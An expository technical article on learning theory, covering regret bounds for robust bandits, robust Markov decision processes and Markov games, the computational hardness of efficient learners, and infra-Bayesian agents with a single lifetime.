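### From estimates to decisions

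The algorithm that uses the coefficient is called Estimations to Decisions. It needs an estimator with two guarantees, each of which holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The estimator's total inaccuracy relative to any true hypothesis is at most β, and its total optimism is at most α. The algorithm sets ε = √(β/T) and repeats four steps:

1. The estimator produces a forecast for every action.
2. The agent computes the probabilities p that attain the minimum in the fuzzy coefficient, using only the hypotheses it has not yet discarded.
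3. It draws an action from p and observes the outcome.
4. It discards every hypothesis from which the forecasts so far have a total squared distance above β.

Appel and Kosoy prove that, for every true hypothesis in the class, the regret is at most

2T·dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ.

The proof splits each round's regret into two parts. The first is the forecast reward minus the expected reward, which adds up to at most α. The second is V(H) minus the forecast reward, where H is a true hypothesis. Let ℓ be the squared distance from the forecast to H in a given round.

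If ℓ ≤ ε², the weighting that puts all the weight on H is permitted, so the second part is at most dec(ε). If ℓ is larger, H may still have weight ε²/ℓ, so the second part is at most (ℓ/ε²)·dec(ε). In both cases it is at most (1 + ℓ/ε²)·dec(ε). The distances ℓ add up to at most β, and β/ε² = T, so the sum over all rounds is at most 2T·dec(ε). Each of the estimator's two guarantees fails with probability at most δ, and a failure adds at most T, so together they add at most 2Tδ to the bound.

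The second case requires the soft limit, because with a sharp limit the coefficient would give no bound for rounds in which ℓ exceeds ε².

For a finite class, β grows with T only through the choice of δ, and α grows like √T. So if the coefficient is proportional to ε, the regret grows like √T up to logarithmic factors. Appel and Kosoy get their improved bound for linear constraints by showing that the coefficient is at most of order ε·ln(1/ε) in that case.

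### Which classes an agent can learn

Appel and Kosoy call a class learnable if some algorithm's regret grows no faster than T^q for some q below 1. Their test has two halves:

- If dec(ε) shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε, and some estimator keeps α and β below a power of T less than 1, the class is learnable.
- If dec(ε) shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, the class is not learnable, whatever the algorithm.

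The first half depends on the estimator. Finite classes always have a good estimator, as do classes of finite dimension with finitely many outcomes, but larger classes may not. The test is therefore complete only for classes in which estimation is possible.

It also leaves a wide range for the actual rate. The table gives the exponents of T in the two general bounds, ignoring logarithmic factors and the contribution from estimation.

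| Coefficient proportional to | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 1/2 | none |
| ε^(1/2) | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| ε^(1/3) | 5/6 | 3/4 |

The upper bound follows from setting ε = 1/√T. For the lower bound, Appel and Kosoy take the forecast that makes the coefficient largest. Under each hypothesis, they let nature use the permitted distribution closest to that forecast. The agent then sees almost the same outcomes under many hypotheses, so it cannot adapt to the true one.

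But nature's imitation is imperfect, and the agent might exploit the difference, so the proof subtracts an error of order ε√T, up to logarithms, from the coefficient. If the coefficient is ε^(1/2), it exceeds this error only when ε is below about 1/T. Near this limit, the coefficient is about 1/√T, and the regret is at least of order √T. If the coefficient is ε, the error is always larger, and the argument gives no lower bound on the regret.

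The search over a sphere of directions shows that the general lower bound on regret can be far too low. In that example, nature's answer to an action contradicted a hypothesis only if the action lay in a small cap of directions. Whatever probabilities p the agent chooses, some hypothesis has a cap that actions drawn from p almost never land in. With nature's answer as the forecast, the coefficient in D dimensions is at least of order ε^(4/(D−1)). For D = 11, this is ε^0.4, and the general lower bound is only T^0.67. The direct counting argument gives T^0.8, which has the same exponent as the upper bound for a coefficient of ε^0.4 before accounting for estimation.

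The power 4/(D−1) is positive in every finite dimension but tends to zero as D grows. In infinitely many dimensions, the coefficient would shrink more slowly than any power of ε, so halfspaces would not be learnable.

### Acting over an episode

Many tasks take several actions, and the early ones affect what the agent can do later. One of Appel and Kosoy's examples is a robot that cleans or cooks in a home. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's own movements fairly well. The behaviour of the people in the home is harder to describe and may depend on what the robot did before, so a set of distributions suits it better.

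A robust Markov decision process models such tasks. From here on, S is the number of states, A the number of actions in each state, H the number of steps in an episode and T the number of episodes. For every step, state and action, the process has a credal set of distributions over the next reward and state. After each action, nature picks a distribution from the set. After H steps, a new episode begins from the start.

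Most research on these processes assumes that the agent trains in a simulator whose probabilities lie at the centre of each credal set. Appel and Kosoy's agent instead has to learn from whatever nature does, without knowing the credal sets.

The framework applies to episodes if we treat each whole episode as a single round. The "action" is then a policy, which gives the probability of each action at every step and in every state, and the "outcome" is the full record of states, actions and rewards. There are far too many policies to treat each one separately, as Exp3 would. With H = 10 steps, S = 20 states and A = 5 actions, there are already about 10^140 deterministic policies.

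### Why the benchmark is the maximin value

One could also compare the agent with the best fixed policy in hindsight, as is usual for adversarial bandits. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, show that this comparison can be hopeless. They study a two-player game in which the learner sees the states and its own rewards but not the opponent's moves. For some opponents, the regret against the best policy in hindsight is at least of order

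min(√(2^H·T), T).

The proof uses a combination lock. Each step has two states and two actions, and the learner must enter a secret sequence of H bits to get a higher reward at the end. Which action enters the correct bit depends on the current state. The opponent keeps the secret sequence fixed but randomizes the states in every episode, so the states look like coin flips whatever the learner does. Only the final reward is informative, so the learner has to search through 2^H combinations, or about a billion for 30 steps.

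A single fixed policy opens the lock every time, so the best policy in hindsight earns the higher reward in every episode. The maximin value is lower, because the opponent could have prevented the learner from ever opening the lock. A learner that never finds the combination therefore has no maximin regret.

This makes maximin regret achievable, but it also means a low-regret agent may miss a pattern that a better-informed agent could exploit. *Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium* (2020) uses the same benchmark for games in which the learner sees the opponent's moves.

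Against this benchmark, Tian and colleagues obtain a regret of order H²·(SA)^(1/3)·T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, once T is at least H³SA. The bound does not depend on how many moves the opponent has. Their algorithm runs a separate bandit method in every state at every step and gives it the immediate reward plus an estimate of the next state's value.

### A halfspace for every state

Appel and Kosoy improve the dependence on T from T^(2/3) to √T for robust decision processes. Their regret is of order

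H·√(S³AT),

again up to logarithmic factors. They scale rewards so that, under at least one of nature's permitted strategies, the expected reward still to come is never more than 1, whatever the agent's policy.

The main obstacle is estimation, because the credal sets in a robust decision process can have any convex shape. The class therefore has infinite dimension, and the usual estimator has no useful bound. Appel and Kosoy avoid this problem by replacing each hypothesis with a simpler surrogate.

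Take any robust decision process and a policy that is optimal in the worst case. This policy can always be one that picks a single action in each state. Let the value of a state be the worst-case expected reward from there on under this policy. In each state, the surrogate keeps only one constraint, on the action that the policy picks:

expected (reward + value of the next state) ≥ value of the current state.

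Any other action may lead to any outcome. Suppose the chosen action gives no immediate reward and leads to a state worth 0.8 with a probability between 0.5 and 0.7, and otherwise to a state worth 0.2. The worst case is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so the surrogate requires an expected total of at least 0.5. It would also allow an action that gives an immediate reward of 0.3 and always leads to the worse state, because that total is also 0.5.

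The surrogate is true whenever the original hypothesis is, because every distribution in the original credal set satisfies the inequality. It also has the same maximin value, since following the chosen actions still guarantees the value of each state. Low regret relative to the surrogate therefore implies low regret relative to the original.

The surrogate is much easier to estimate. For each pair of step and state, it contains one chosen action, one value for each possible next state, and one bound. With H = 10 steps and S = 20 states, that makes 200 actions and 4,200 numbers. Appel and Kosoy build a prediction market with separate bettors for these constraints, and its total inaccuracy is of order HS², up to logarithms.

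The constraints are halfspaces, as they were on the sphere, where they made learning very slow. They do much less harm here because each state has only A actions, so nature cannot hide the constrained action among infinitely many others. Appel and Kosoy measure distance by adding up the forecast errors over the steps of an episode, and show that the coefficient is then at most of order √(HSA)·ε, as one would expect for a bandit with HSA actions. With ε² of order HS²/T, the regret is of order T·√(HSA)·√(HS²/T), which equals H·√(S³AT). One of the three factors of S under the root comes from exploring the states, and the other two come from estimating the constraints.

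### How many episodes it takes

With H = 10, S = 20 and A = 5, the product H²S³A is 4 million, so the bound is √(4,000,000·T), ignoring constants and logarithms. If the agent's total reward per episode is at most 1, its regret cannot exceed T, so the bound is uninformative until T exceeds 4 million episodes.

When rewards are rescaled to a total of 1 per episode, the older bound of Tian and colleagues becomes useful after 100,000 episodes. The new bound is smaller than theirs only when T exceeds S⁷A, which is 6.4 billion episodes here.

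The two bounds also apply to somewhat different problems. Appel and Kosoy describe theirs as an improvement on the older one, but Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, point out that Appel and Kosoy's bound uses a weaker benchmark. Both players move at the same time in the games of Tian and colleagues, whereas nature moves after seeing the agent's action in a robust decision process.

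Suppose a player names one of two colours and earns 1 for matching the opponent's choice. If both choose at once, the player can secure an average of 0.5 by tossing a coin, but if the opponent chooses after seeing the player's colour, the player can secure only 0. A guarantee relative to 0 does little to show that the player will earn close to 0.5, so Appel and Kosoy's bound does not carry over to simultaneous games.

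Results for simultaneous games mostly carry over to robust decision processes, because one can let the opponent choose a reply to each possible action before the agent acts. This gives the opponent many more moves, but the bounds do not depend on the number of moves. The main restriction is that the opponent in these games fixes its policy at the start of each episode, whereas nature in Appel and Kosoy's setting can also react to events within the episode.

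Liu and colleagues prove the first √T bound for simultaneous games with unseen opponents. Their benchmark is stricter than the value of the game, since it considers only the policies the opponent used. If the opponent never changes its policy, the benchmark is the value of the best policy against it.

They also explain why the older approach had trouble getting below T^(2/3). Suppose a state has cost 0 in the first 990,000 of a million episodes and cost 1 in each of the last 10,000. A running average of the cost never rises above 0.01, so the estimates for the last 10,000 episodes add up to at most 100, while the actual total is 10,000. The learner relies on these estimates when making choices at earlier steps. Giving more weight to recent episodes makes the estimates adjust faster but also makes them noisier. If the learner restarts its estimates every W episodes, the delay in adjusting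 adds about W to the total error and the noise adds about T/√W. These two amounts are equal when W is about T^(2/3), which makes the total error of order T^(2/3) as well.

The new algorithm keeps many tables, each of which predicts the future loss from every state. After every episode, it updates their weights according to how consistent each one's predictions are from one step to the next. At each state, it mixes the tables' policies so that the predictions stay in line with the loss of the policy it follows.

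The table compares the three bounds for H = 10, S = 20 and A = 5, with rewards scaled to total at most 1 per episode. The bounds are shown without constants or logarithms.

| Result | Bound on regret | Episodes until it is below 1 per episode | Episodes until it is below 0.1 per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | H·(SA)^(1/3)·T^(2/3) | 100,000 | 100 million |
| Appel and Kosoy | H·√(S³AT) | 4 million | 400 million |
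| Liu and colleagues | H^(3/2)·S·√(AT) | 2 million | 200 million |

The oldest of the three bounds is the best up to 800 million episodes, after which the bound from Liu and colleagues is better. All three may be far from the best possible bound. The lower bound that Liu and colleagues cite comes from ordinary decision processes, and in this example it would allow a learner to succeed after about 1,000 episodes.

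Only the algorithm of Tian and colleagues is computationally efficient. Kosoy and Pathak call a learner efficient if its running time is polynomial and its regret is at most T^(1−c) times a polynomial in the size of the problem, for some fixed c > 0. A regret of order T^(2/3) meets this standard. Appel and Kosoy asked in 2025 whether a polynomial-time algorithm could achieve √T regret. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues does not settle the question, because the number of tables it keeps grows exponentially with the number of states.

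## The computing time a learner needs

A regret bound is stated in terms of the number of rounds and doesn't account for the computation between them. For example, the √T algorithm for games with unseen opponents keeps exponentially many tables, so no real computer could run it on a large problem. Its regret bound therefore guarantees nothing for an agent with limited computing power.

Sometimes no faster algorithm can replace the slow one. *Online Sparse Linear Regression* (Foster, Kale and Karloff, 2016) studies a learner that may look at only a few features of each case before predicting a number, like a doctor who can order only a few tests. The paper compares this learner with the best linear formula that uses k of the d features. If the learner may see at least k + 2 features, one algorithm achieves regret of order √T, but it keeps separate statistics for every set of k features. With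 100 features and k = 10, there are about 17 trillion sets.

They also prove that no algorithm with polynomial running time per round can achieve regret of order T^(1−δ), for any δ > 0, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomized algorithm. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most computer scientists believe that many of them cannot be solved quickly.

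### Why sublinear regret is too weak a demand

Kosoy and Pathak call a learner efficient if it runs in time polynomial in T and in N, the length of the problem's description in bits, and if its regret is at most P(N)·T^(1−α) for some polynomial P and some constant α > 0.

If the definition required only that regret per round tend to zero, a delaying trick that Leonard Pitt described in 1989 would make it nearly meaningless. Suppose good choices require 2^N computing steps. The learner can act at random for the first 2^N rounds and then start computing. By then T exceeds 2^N, so the running time is polynomial in T. For any fixed problem, the regret per round tends to zero, but with N = 60 the learner acts at random for about 10^18 rounds. The bound P(N)·T^(1−α) excludes this learner because its regret after 2^N rounds can be proportional to 2^N, far above the bound when N is large.

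The delaying trick is hard to rule out in other ways. Another researcher had proposed three restrictions to stop it when a program learns a language from examples. In *Difficulties in Forcing Fairness of Polynomial Time Inductive Inference*, Case and Kötzing (2009) found that some delaying tricks satisfy all three.

### A learner that starts with almost no possibilities

Kosoy left open whether IUCB, or any other low-regret algorithm for linear constraints, could run efficiently. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak gave an efficient learner for a special case. Actions x and outcomes y are points in two balls, which we can rescale to radius 1. The reward is a·x + b·y, where a and b are known vectors. Each hypothesis consists of equations for the mean outcome m,

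Cm + Bx + d = 0,

with unknown coefficients C, B and d. The traffic example does not fit, because its reward multiplies waiting times, which depend on the action, by numbers of trips.

The learner combines an action and an outcome into one vector, w = (1, x, y), with q coordinates. The vectors that satisfy the true equations form a linear subspace. The learner does not try to find the equations. Instead, it keeps an ellipsoid of vectors that it regards as possible, namely all w with w·M⁻¹w ≤ 1 for some matrix M. At first M is the identity matrix divided by n, where n is a block length. The ellipsoid is then a ball of radius 1/√n, too small to contain any outcome for any action. The learner repeats three steps:

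1. If some action has no outcome inside the ellipsoid, it chooses such an action. Otherwise, it chooses the action with the highest worst-case reward over the outcomes inside.
2. It plays this action for n rounds and averages the outcomes.
3. If the vector w for the average lies outside the ellipsoid, it adds the matrix wwᵀ to M, which stretches the ellipsoid to include w.

IUCB starts with every hypothesis and discards those that conflict with the data. This learner instead starts with almost no outcomes and adds the ones nature has used. Both are optimistic. This learner overestimates what its actions guarantee when it is missing some of the outcomes nature can choose.

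### Options that nature never uses

Overlooking one of nature's options does no harm until nature uses it. Suppose an action is a number x between −1 and 1, an outcome is a point (u, v) in a disc of radius 1, and the reward is v − 0.1x. The true hypothesis fixes the mean of u at 0.4 + 0.4x and does not restrict v.

At x = −1 the mean of u is 0, so nature can lower the mean of v to −1, and the worst-case reward is −0.9. At x = 1 the mean of u is 0.8, so the mean of v can't go below −0.6 within the disc, and the worst-case reward is −0.7, which is the maximin value.

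Now suppose nature always keeps v at 0. After one block at x = 1 and one at x = −1, the ellipsoid contains only outcomes with v close to 0. The learner expects a reward of about −0.1x and settles on x = −1. This is not the maximin action, but it earns 0.1 per round, far more than −0.7. The learner never finds out that v can vary, because v is 0 in all of its data.

If nature lowers v to −1 at the start of a later block, the learner loses 0.2 per round relative to the maximin value until the block ends. The average then lies far outside the ellipsoid, so the learner finds out that nature can make v negative and stretches the ellipsoid to include negative values. The worst case at x = −1 is now −0.9, so the learner moves to x = 1, where nature cannot lower the expected reward below −0.7.

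### Three lemmas and a rate of T^(2/3)

Kosoy and Pathak's regret bound rests on three lemmas:

- The ellipsoid stays within a distance of order 1/√n of the true subspace. As in the proof for IUCB, only random noise moves the average outcome of a block away from the true equations, and this noise is of order 1/√n.
- If w is at distance δ from the subspace, the reward is at most Gδ below the action's true worst case. Here G = √3·(1 + 1/S)·|b|, and S is the same measure of how far the constraints are from tangency as in the bound for IUCB.
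- The learner enlarges the ellipsoid at most about q(4 + 2 log₂ n) times. Each enlargement more than doubles the determinant of M, and the determinant cannot grow without limit because no w is longer than √3.

If a block does not enlarge the ellipsoid, its average outcome lies inside the ellipsoid, so the average reward is at least the worst case that the learner calculated for the action it played. No other action had a higher calculated worst case. By the first two lemmas, the calculated worst case of the true maximin action is at most of order 1/√n below the maximin value. These blocks therefore add regret of order T/√n in total.

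A block that enlarges the ellipsoid can add an amount of order n to the total, but there are only about log n such blocks, so the total is of order n log n + T/√n. With n = T^(2/3), both terms are of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

### Ending blocks early

Fixed blocks waste rounds, because the learner keeps playing an action even after a few outcomes have clearly contradicted its expectations. Kosoy and Pathak's faster learner can end a block after any round. It also replaces the sharp boundary of the ellipsoid with a penalty, g(x, y) = w·M⁻¹w, and gives each action the score

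min over all outcomes y of [reward + λ·g(x, y)].

An outcome unlike any the learner has seen gets a high penalty, so it has little effect on the score, but the learner no longer rules it out.

With high probability, the reward is never more than c√g below the action's true worst case, where c does not depend on the action or the outcome. For any λ > 0, c√g is at most λg + c²/(4λ). The score of the true maximin action is therefore at most c²/(4λ) below the maximin value, and the chosen action scores at least as high. After n rounds of a block, the regret in that block is then at most

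λ·n·g + n·c²/(4λ),

where g is the penalty of the average outcome so far.

The learner can compute n·g after every round, and it ends the block as soon as n·g reaches 1. The last outcome can raise n·g to at most 4, so the first term is at most 4λ however long the block lasts. The learner then adds n·wwᵀ to M, which at least doubles the determinant of M, so there are about log T blocks. The total regret is of order λ log T + T/λ, which is √T up to logarithmic factors when λ = √T.

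In the example with the disc, suppose v has been 0 for 10,000 rounds of a block and drops to −1. The block then ends within 101 rounds, but the learner needs several more blocks before it changes its action.

Kosoy and Pathak credit OpenAI's model GPT 6 Astra with the improvement from T^(2/3) to √T. As with IUCB, no learner can achieve a better power of T, but the constants are very large. In the disc example, the explicit bound exceeds the whole range of the reward for about the first 400 billion rounds. The bound also grows like 1/S², compared with 1/S for IUCB.

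### Turning the choice of action into a quadratic program

To choose an action, the learner has to maximize a score that is itself a minimum. Kosoy and Pathak use duality to rewrite the minimum as a maximum. For single numbers w and m > 0, the idea is that

λw²/m = max over z of [zw − mz²/(4λ)],

with the maximum at z = 2λw/m. The same identity holds for vectors, with M in place of m. The penalty is then a maximum over a vector z, which we can split into z₀, z₁ and z₂ to match the three parts of w = (1, x, y).

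The score is now a minimum over y of a maximum over z. The expression inside is linear in y and concave in z, so a minimax theorem allows the two operations to change places. For fixed z, the only part that depends on y is (b + z₂)·y, and its minimum over the unit ball is −|b + z₂|. The score of action x is therefore

a·x + max over z of [z₀ + z₁·x − |b + z₂| − z·Mz/(4λ)].

The learner can now maximize over x and z together. This is still not a standard convex problem, because z₁·x is a product of two unknowns. But Kosoy and Pathak replace |b + z₂| with an extra variable and obtain a quadratic program with six quadratic constraints, whatever the dimensions of the two balls.

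*A note on polynomial solvability of the CDT problem* (Bienstock, 2014) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for quadratic programs with a fixed number of quadratic constraints, if one of them confines the variables to an ellipsoid. The solution is approximate, but an error of 1/T in the score adds at most 1 to the total regret. The learner solves one such program per block, so it solves at most 80 in a million rounds of the disc example.

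### Small changes that make learning hard

The computing time depends heavily on the shapes of the two sets. The table compares the efficient case with four variations. A simplex generalizes the triangle and tetrahedron to d dimensions and has d + 1 corners.

| Actions | Outcomes | Coefficients of the outcome | Efficient learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Ball | Same for every action | Yes |
| Simplex | Ball | Same for every action | Yes |
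| Ball | Simplex | Same for every action | No, unless NP ⊆ BPP |
| Polytope | Ball | Same for every action | No, unless NP ⊆ BPP |
| Ball | Ball | Vary with the action | No, unless NP ⊆ BPP |

BPP is the class of problems that randomized algorithms can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. The negative results rule out a single learner that is efficient for every problem of the given kind, but particular problems may still be easy.

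In all three negative cases, planning is NP-hard, so even an agent that knows the true hypothesis cannot quickly find its best action. Learning must be hard too, because an efficient learner could be used to solve the planning problem. The learner would play T rounds against a simulated nature that always gives nearly the worst permitted outcome, and one of its T actions would then be picked at random. On average, the worst-case value of this action is below the maximin value by at most about R(T)/T. If R(T) is at most 100√T, for example, 100 million simulated rounds are enough to bring the average shortfall down to about 0.01. A delaying learner could take exponentially long to get that close.

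**Simplex of outcomes.** Kosoy and Pathak reduce MAX-CUT, an NP-hard problem, to planning. The MAX-CUT problem is to divide a graph's vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. In their construction, the action has one coordinate per edge, and the outcome has two nonnegative coordinates, yᵢ and yᵢ′, for each vertex i. The action fixes the difference tᵢ = yᵢ − yᵢ′, and the reward is the sum of all the yᵢ and yᵢ′. The smallest possible value of yᵢ + yᵢ′ is |tᵢ|, so the worst-case reward is the sum of the |tᵢ|. Maximizing this sum requires choosing a sign for each tᵢ, which divides the vertices into two groups. The maximin value is proportional to the square root of the largest possible number of edges between the groups.

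When the actions form a polytope, some corner is always optimal. This is because if several actions each have a permitted mean outcome, the average of these outcomes is permitted for the average action, so the worst case of the average action is never better than the average of the worst cases. A simplex has few enough corners that the agent can run Exp3 on them, with regret of order √(dT) up to logarithmic factors. But a cube in d dimensions has 2^d corners. Kosoy and Pathak use a cube with one coordinate per vertex of a graph, and a worst-case reward that rises with the sum of (xᵢ − xⱼ)² over the edges. At a corner every coordinate is 1 or −1, which splits the vertices into two groups. The sum is then four times the number of edges between the groups, so the best corner solves MAX-CUT.

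The quadratic program also fails for a cube, because a cube needs 2d linear constraints rather than a fixed number. Bienstock notes that minimizing a quadratic function over a ball becomes NP-hard under arbitrary additional linear constraints.

**Trilinear constraints.** In the efficient case, the matrix C that multiplies the outcome is the same for every action, but Kosoy's original framework also allows C to depend on the action. Each term of the equations may then contain one coordinate of the action, one of the hypothesis and one of the outcome. Chains of such equations can force some outcome coordinates to equal products of three quantities that the agent controls. The reward can therefore be a cubic polynomial whose maximum over a ball gives the size of a graph's largest clique, a set of vertices that are all joined to each other. Each action determines the mean outcome, and all the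 hypotheses make the same predictions, so the agent has nothing to learn and the difficulty lies entirely in finding the best action.

### Easy planning, hard learning

Planning can also be easy when learning is hard. In Kosoy and Pathak's example, each action and each hypothesis is a set of k out of n vertices. An outcome gives every pair of vertices a number between 0 and 1, and the reward is the average number over the pairs inside the agent's set. Under hypothesis U, the number for each pair inside U has mean 1, and nature chooses the numbers for all other pairs. An agent that knows U can play U and earn a reward of 1.

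Suppose a graph contains a clique of k vertices. In every round, nature assigns 1 to each pair of vertices joined by an edge and 0 to every other pair. Any hypothesis whose set is a clique is consistent with these numbers. The agent sees the whole graph after one round, so with unlimited computing power it could find a clique and have no further regret. But any set that is not a clique loses at least 2/(k(k − 1)) per round. An efficient learner would therefore have to find a clique within a polynomial number of rounds, which is NP-hard.

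Fitting a hypothesis to the data is also hard in this example, because the hypotheses that fit are exactly the cliques. *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* (Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) shows that learning can be hard even when both planning and fitting are easy. In its ordinary bandit problem, the digits of one action's reward encode a logical formula. If the formula has a solution, playing the first solution as an action gives a reward that identifies which remaining action could have a reward of 1. An agent with unlimited computing power can identify the best action in two tries, but a polynomial-time learner would have to solve the formula, which is NP-hard in general.

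The encoding relies on exact rewards, but Brukhim and colleagues explain that a similar construction works with substantial noise if the learner is allowed a number of tries that grows roughly as the square of the number of variables in the formula. Kosoy and Pathak ask which subroutines, besides a planner, would guarantee an efficient learner. This example shows that a subroutine for fitting hypotheses to data is not enough in general, because ordinary bandits are a special case of robust bandits.

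## A single lifetime without resets

The learners described so far either face the same problem in every round or start each episode from the same state. An agent with one continuing history has no such resets, so an early action may affect everything that follows. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents that Kosoy and Appel have developed since 2020, addresses this setting. Its hypotheses are credal sets or generalizations of them. Brittany Gelb's five-part introduction, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025), covers the basic definitions.

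### Hypotheses about a whole history

A policy π determines what the agent does after every possible history of actions and observations. A hypothesis H assigns to each policy π a credal set H(π) of distributions over infinite histories. In the simplest case, H comes from a set of environments. Each environment produces one distribution over histories when it interacts with π, and H(π) is the smallest credal set that contains all these distributions.

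With rewards between 0 and 1, the agent's discounted reward is

(1 − γ)·(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …),

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The factor 1 − γ keeps the total between 0 and 1. An agent with γ = 0.999 cares mostly about the next few thousand rounds, and 1/(1 − γ) = 1,000 serves as a rough measure of its lifetime.

Let L(H, π) be the lower expectation of the discounted reward over H(π), and let V(H) be the highest value of L(H, π) over all policies π. The regret of π under H is V(H) − L(H, π). A class of hypotheses is learnable if one can choose a policy for each γ so that the regret under every hypothesis in the class tends to zero as γ tends to 1. In this limit, a fixed period of exploration sacrifices less of the discounted reward. A thousand rounds can reduce it by up to 0.63 when γ = 0.999, but by at most 0.001 when γ = 0.999999.

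### From a prior to each hypothesis

Suppose the agent gives each of finitely many hypotheses a prior weight, with the weights adding up to 1. It then picks the policy π* that maximizes the weighted sum of the lower expectations L(H, π). The agent treats uncertainty between hypotheses as ordinary probability and assumes the worst only within each hypothesis.

If some policy π has regret at most e under every hypothesis, then π* has regret at most e/w under a true hypothesis with weight w:

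1. V(H) does not depend on the policy, so maximizing the weighted sum of the L(H, π) is the same as minimizing the weighted sum of the regrets.
2. The weighted sum for π is at most e, so the sum for π* is at most e too.
3. No regret is negative, so the true hypothesis's term in the sum for π* is at most e. This term is w times the regret, which is therefore at most e/w.

With e = 0.001 and w = 0.01, the bound e/w is 0.1, which is 100 times e. The agent's regret can be nearly that large. A policy with regret 0.099 under the true hypothesis and none under the others has a weighted regret of 0.00099, so the agent would prefer it to a policy with regret 0.001 under every hypothesis. But the weights stay fixed as γ tends to 1, so if the class is learnable, e and e/w both tend to zero.

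The result extends to infinite lists of hypotheses with positive weights. If every finite part of the list is learnable, the agent can use a policy that suits the first n hypotheses and let n grow slowly as γ tends to 1.

A hypothesis that allows every possible disaster has no effect on which policy such an agent chooses. Its worst case is equally bad for every policy, so it adds the same amount to every policy's score. The harder problem is that finding π* is usually computationally intractable.

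### Actions that cannot be undone

Suppose that under one hypothesis, going left in the first round brings a reward of 1 forever and going right brings 0 forever. Under a second hypothesis, the rewards are swapped. A policy that goes left with probability p has regret 1 − p under the first hypothesis and p under the second. Its regret is therefore at least 0.5 under one of them, whatever γ is, so the class is not learnable. The transfer result still holds, but e is at least 0.5, and with equal weights the bound e/w is at least 1, which is no restriction.

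This example doesn't involve credal sets, since each hypothesis describes a single environment, and adding them wouldn't solve the problem. The agent has to choose before it has any evidence, so its prior determines what it chooses.

The usual workaround is to assume that no such actions exist. Kosoy proved learnability for hypotheses with finitely many states, possibly hidden, in which the agent can get from any state to any other with probability one, whatever nature does. A robot that can break or an animal that can die does not meet this condition.

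An example in *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes*, the fourth part of Gelb's sequence, also has an irreversible outcome. Each year, a conservation group decides whether to protect a tiger population from poachers. With protection, the population has a 6% chance of dying out that year. Without it, the risk is 8% at one level of connection between the tigers' territories and 20% at another. Connection is hard to measure and changes over time, so the hypothesis merges all levels into one state and allows any risk from 8% to 20% without protection.

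Gelb describes this merging of states as a general method. The credal set of a merged state covers every distribution that the original states could produce, so a worst-case guarantee for the simpler model also holds in the detailed one. Gelb also presents Appel and Kosoy's result that, with finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy depends only on the current state. The group therefore only has to compare protecting the tigers every year with never protecting them.

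Suppose a year with living tigers is worth 1, protection costs c per year, and γ is 0.95. If we omit the factor 1 − γ, constant protection is worth (1 − c)/(1 − 0.95 × 0.94), or about 9.35·(1 − c). Never protecting is worth 4.17 if the risk is always 20% and 7.94 if it is always 8%. A cautious group protects the tigers whenever c is below 0.55, whereas a group that assumed a risk of 8% would protect them only if c were below 0.15.

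Learnability does not help with this decision. The tigers eventually die out under either policy, usually within decades, so the discounted reward tends to zero as γ tends to 1. Every policy, including the worse one, therefore has vanishing regret.

### What low regret leaves open

Low regret under every hypothesis in a class does not ensure sensible behaviour in environments outside the class. For example, suppose an agent chooses between action X, which has no loss, and action Y, which has a loss of 1. The agent also incurs a loss of 10 whenever it observes a 1, and none when it observes a 0. Its actions do not affect the observations, so it should always choose X.

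Suppose first that each hypothesis gives a fixed probability of observing a 1, the same in every round. One policy chooses Y as long as the observations run 0, 1, 0, 1, …, and chooses X forever after the first break. Under any of these hypotheses the pattern soon breaks, and the agent chooses Y at most about 2.2 times on average. The policy's regret therefore vanishes as γ tends to 1. But if the observations alternate forever, the agent chooses Y and incurs its loss in every round.

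A richer class can include alternation as a hypothesis, but it will still lack some other regular pattern. For example, no process with finitely many states reliably produces a 1 at exactly the square-free positions, those not divisible by 4, 9, 16 or any other square above 1.

Choosing the optimal policy for a prior helps in simple cases. If actions don't affect observations under any hypothesis, and at least one hypothesis gives every finite sequence a positive probability, the optimal policy never chooses Y, because switching to X would always save money.

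But such an agent can be misled if its actions matter under some of its hypotheses. Suppose the observations spell out a promise in Morse code that 1,000 zeros will follow if the agent chooses Y until round 1,000. The promise is false, and a new one follows for round 10,000, and so on. With a contrived prior, the agent may think each new promise has an even chance of being true, because the messages are very unlikely under its other hypotheses. By a rough calculation, it keeps obeying for about 18% of its expected lifetime. None of its hypotheses involves an irreversible action, so this can happen even when the class is learnable.

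Credal sets close some of these gaps. Each hypothesis now gives an interval for the probability of a 1, and nature may vary the probability within that interval from round to round. The policy that goes wrong when observations alternate still has vanishing regret. If the interval's upper end is below 1, the pattern breaks after a limited number of rounds on average. If the upper end is 1, nature does more harm by showing a 1 every time than by alternating, because the agent then loses 10 per round instead of 6 (5 from the observations and 1 from Y). When the observations do alternate, the only true hypothesis is the interval from 0 to 1. Its worst case is a loss of 10 per round, so an agent losing 6 has no regret.

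A partial description of the pattern can be enough to rule out the mistake. One such hypothesis for the square-free sequence is that a 0 appears at every position divisible by 4 or 9, with no restriction elsewhere. A 1 can then appear in two thirds of the rounds, which gives the agent a worst-case loss of 6.67 per round. The square-free sequence has a 1 in about 61% of positions, and an agent that always chose Y would lose 7.08 per round. Low regret under this hypothesis therefore rules out the mistake. A hypothesis that restricted only multiples of 4 would not be enough, because its worst-case loss is 7.50 per round, which is more than 7.08.

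In general, the guarantee lets an agent waste as much as it gains from good luck that its hypotheses do not explain. Suppose an agent has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand, but its hypotheses put no limits on the weather or anything else. Then the rain stops and it finds a coin in its pocket. If this luck outweighs a burn, the agent can touch the stove and still do better than its worst case. The guarantee then no longer protects it from the stove, even though it has no new evidence about the stove.

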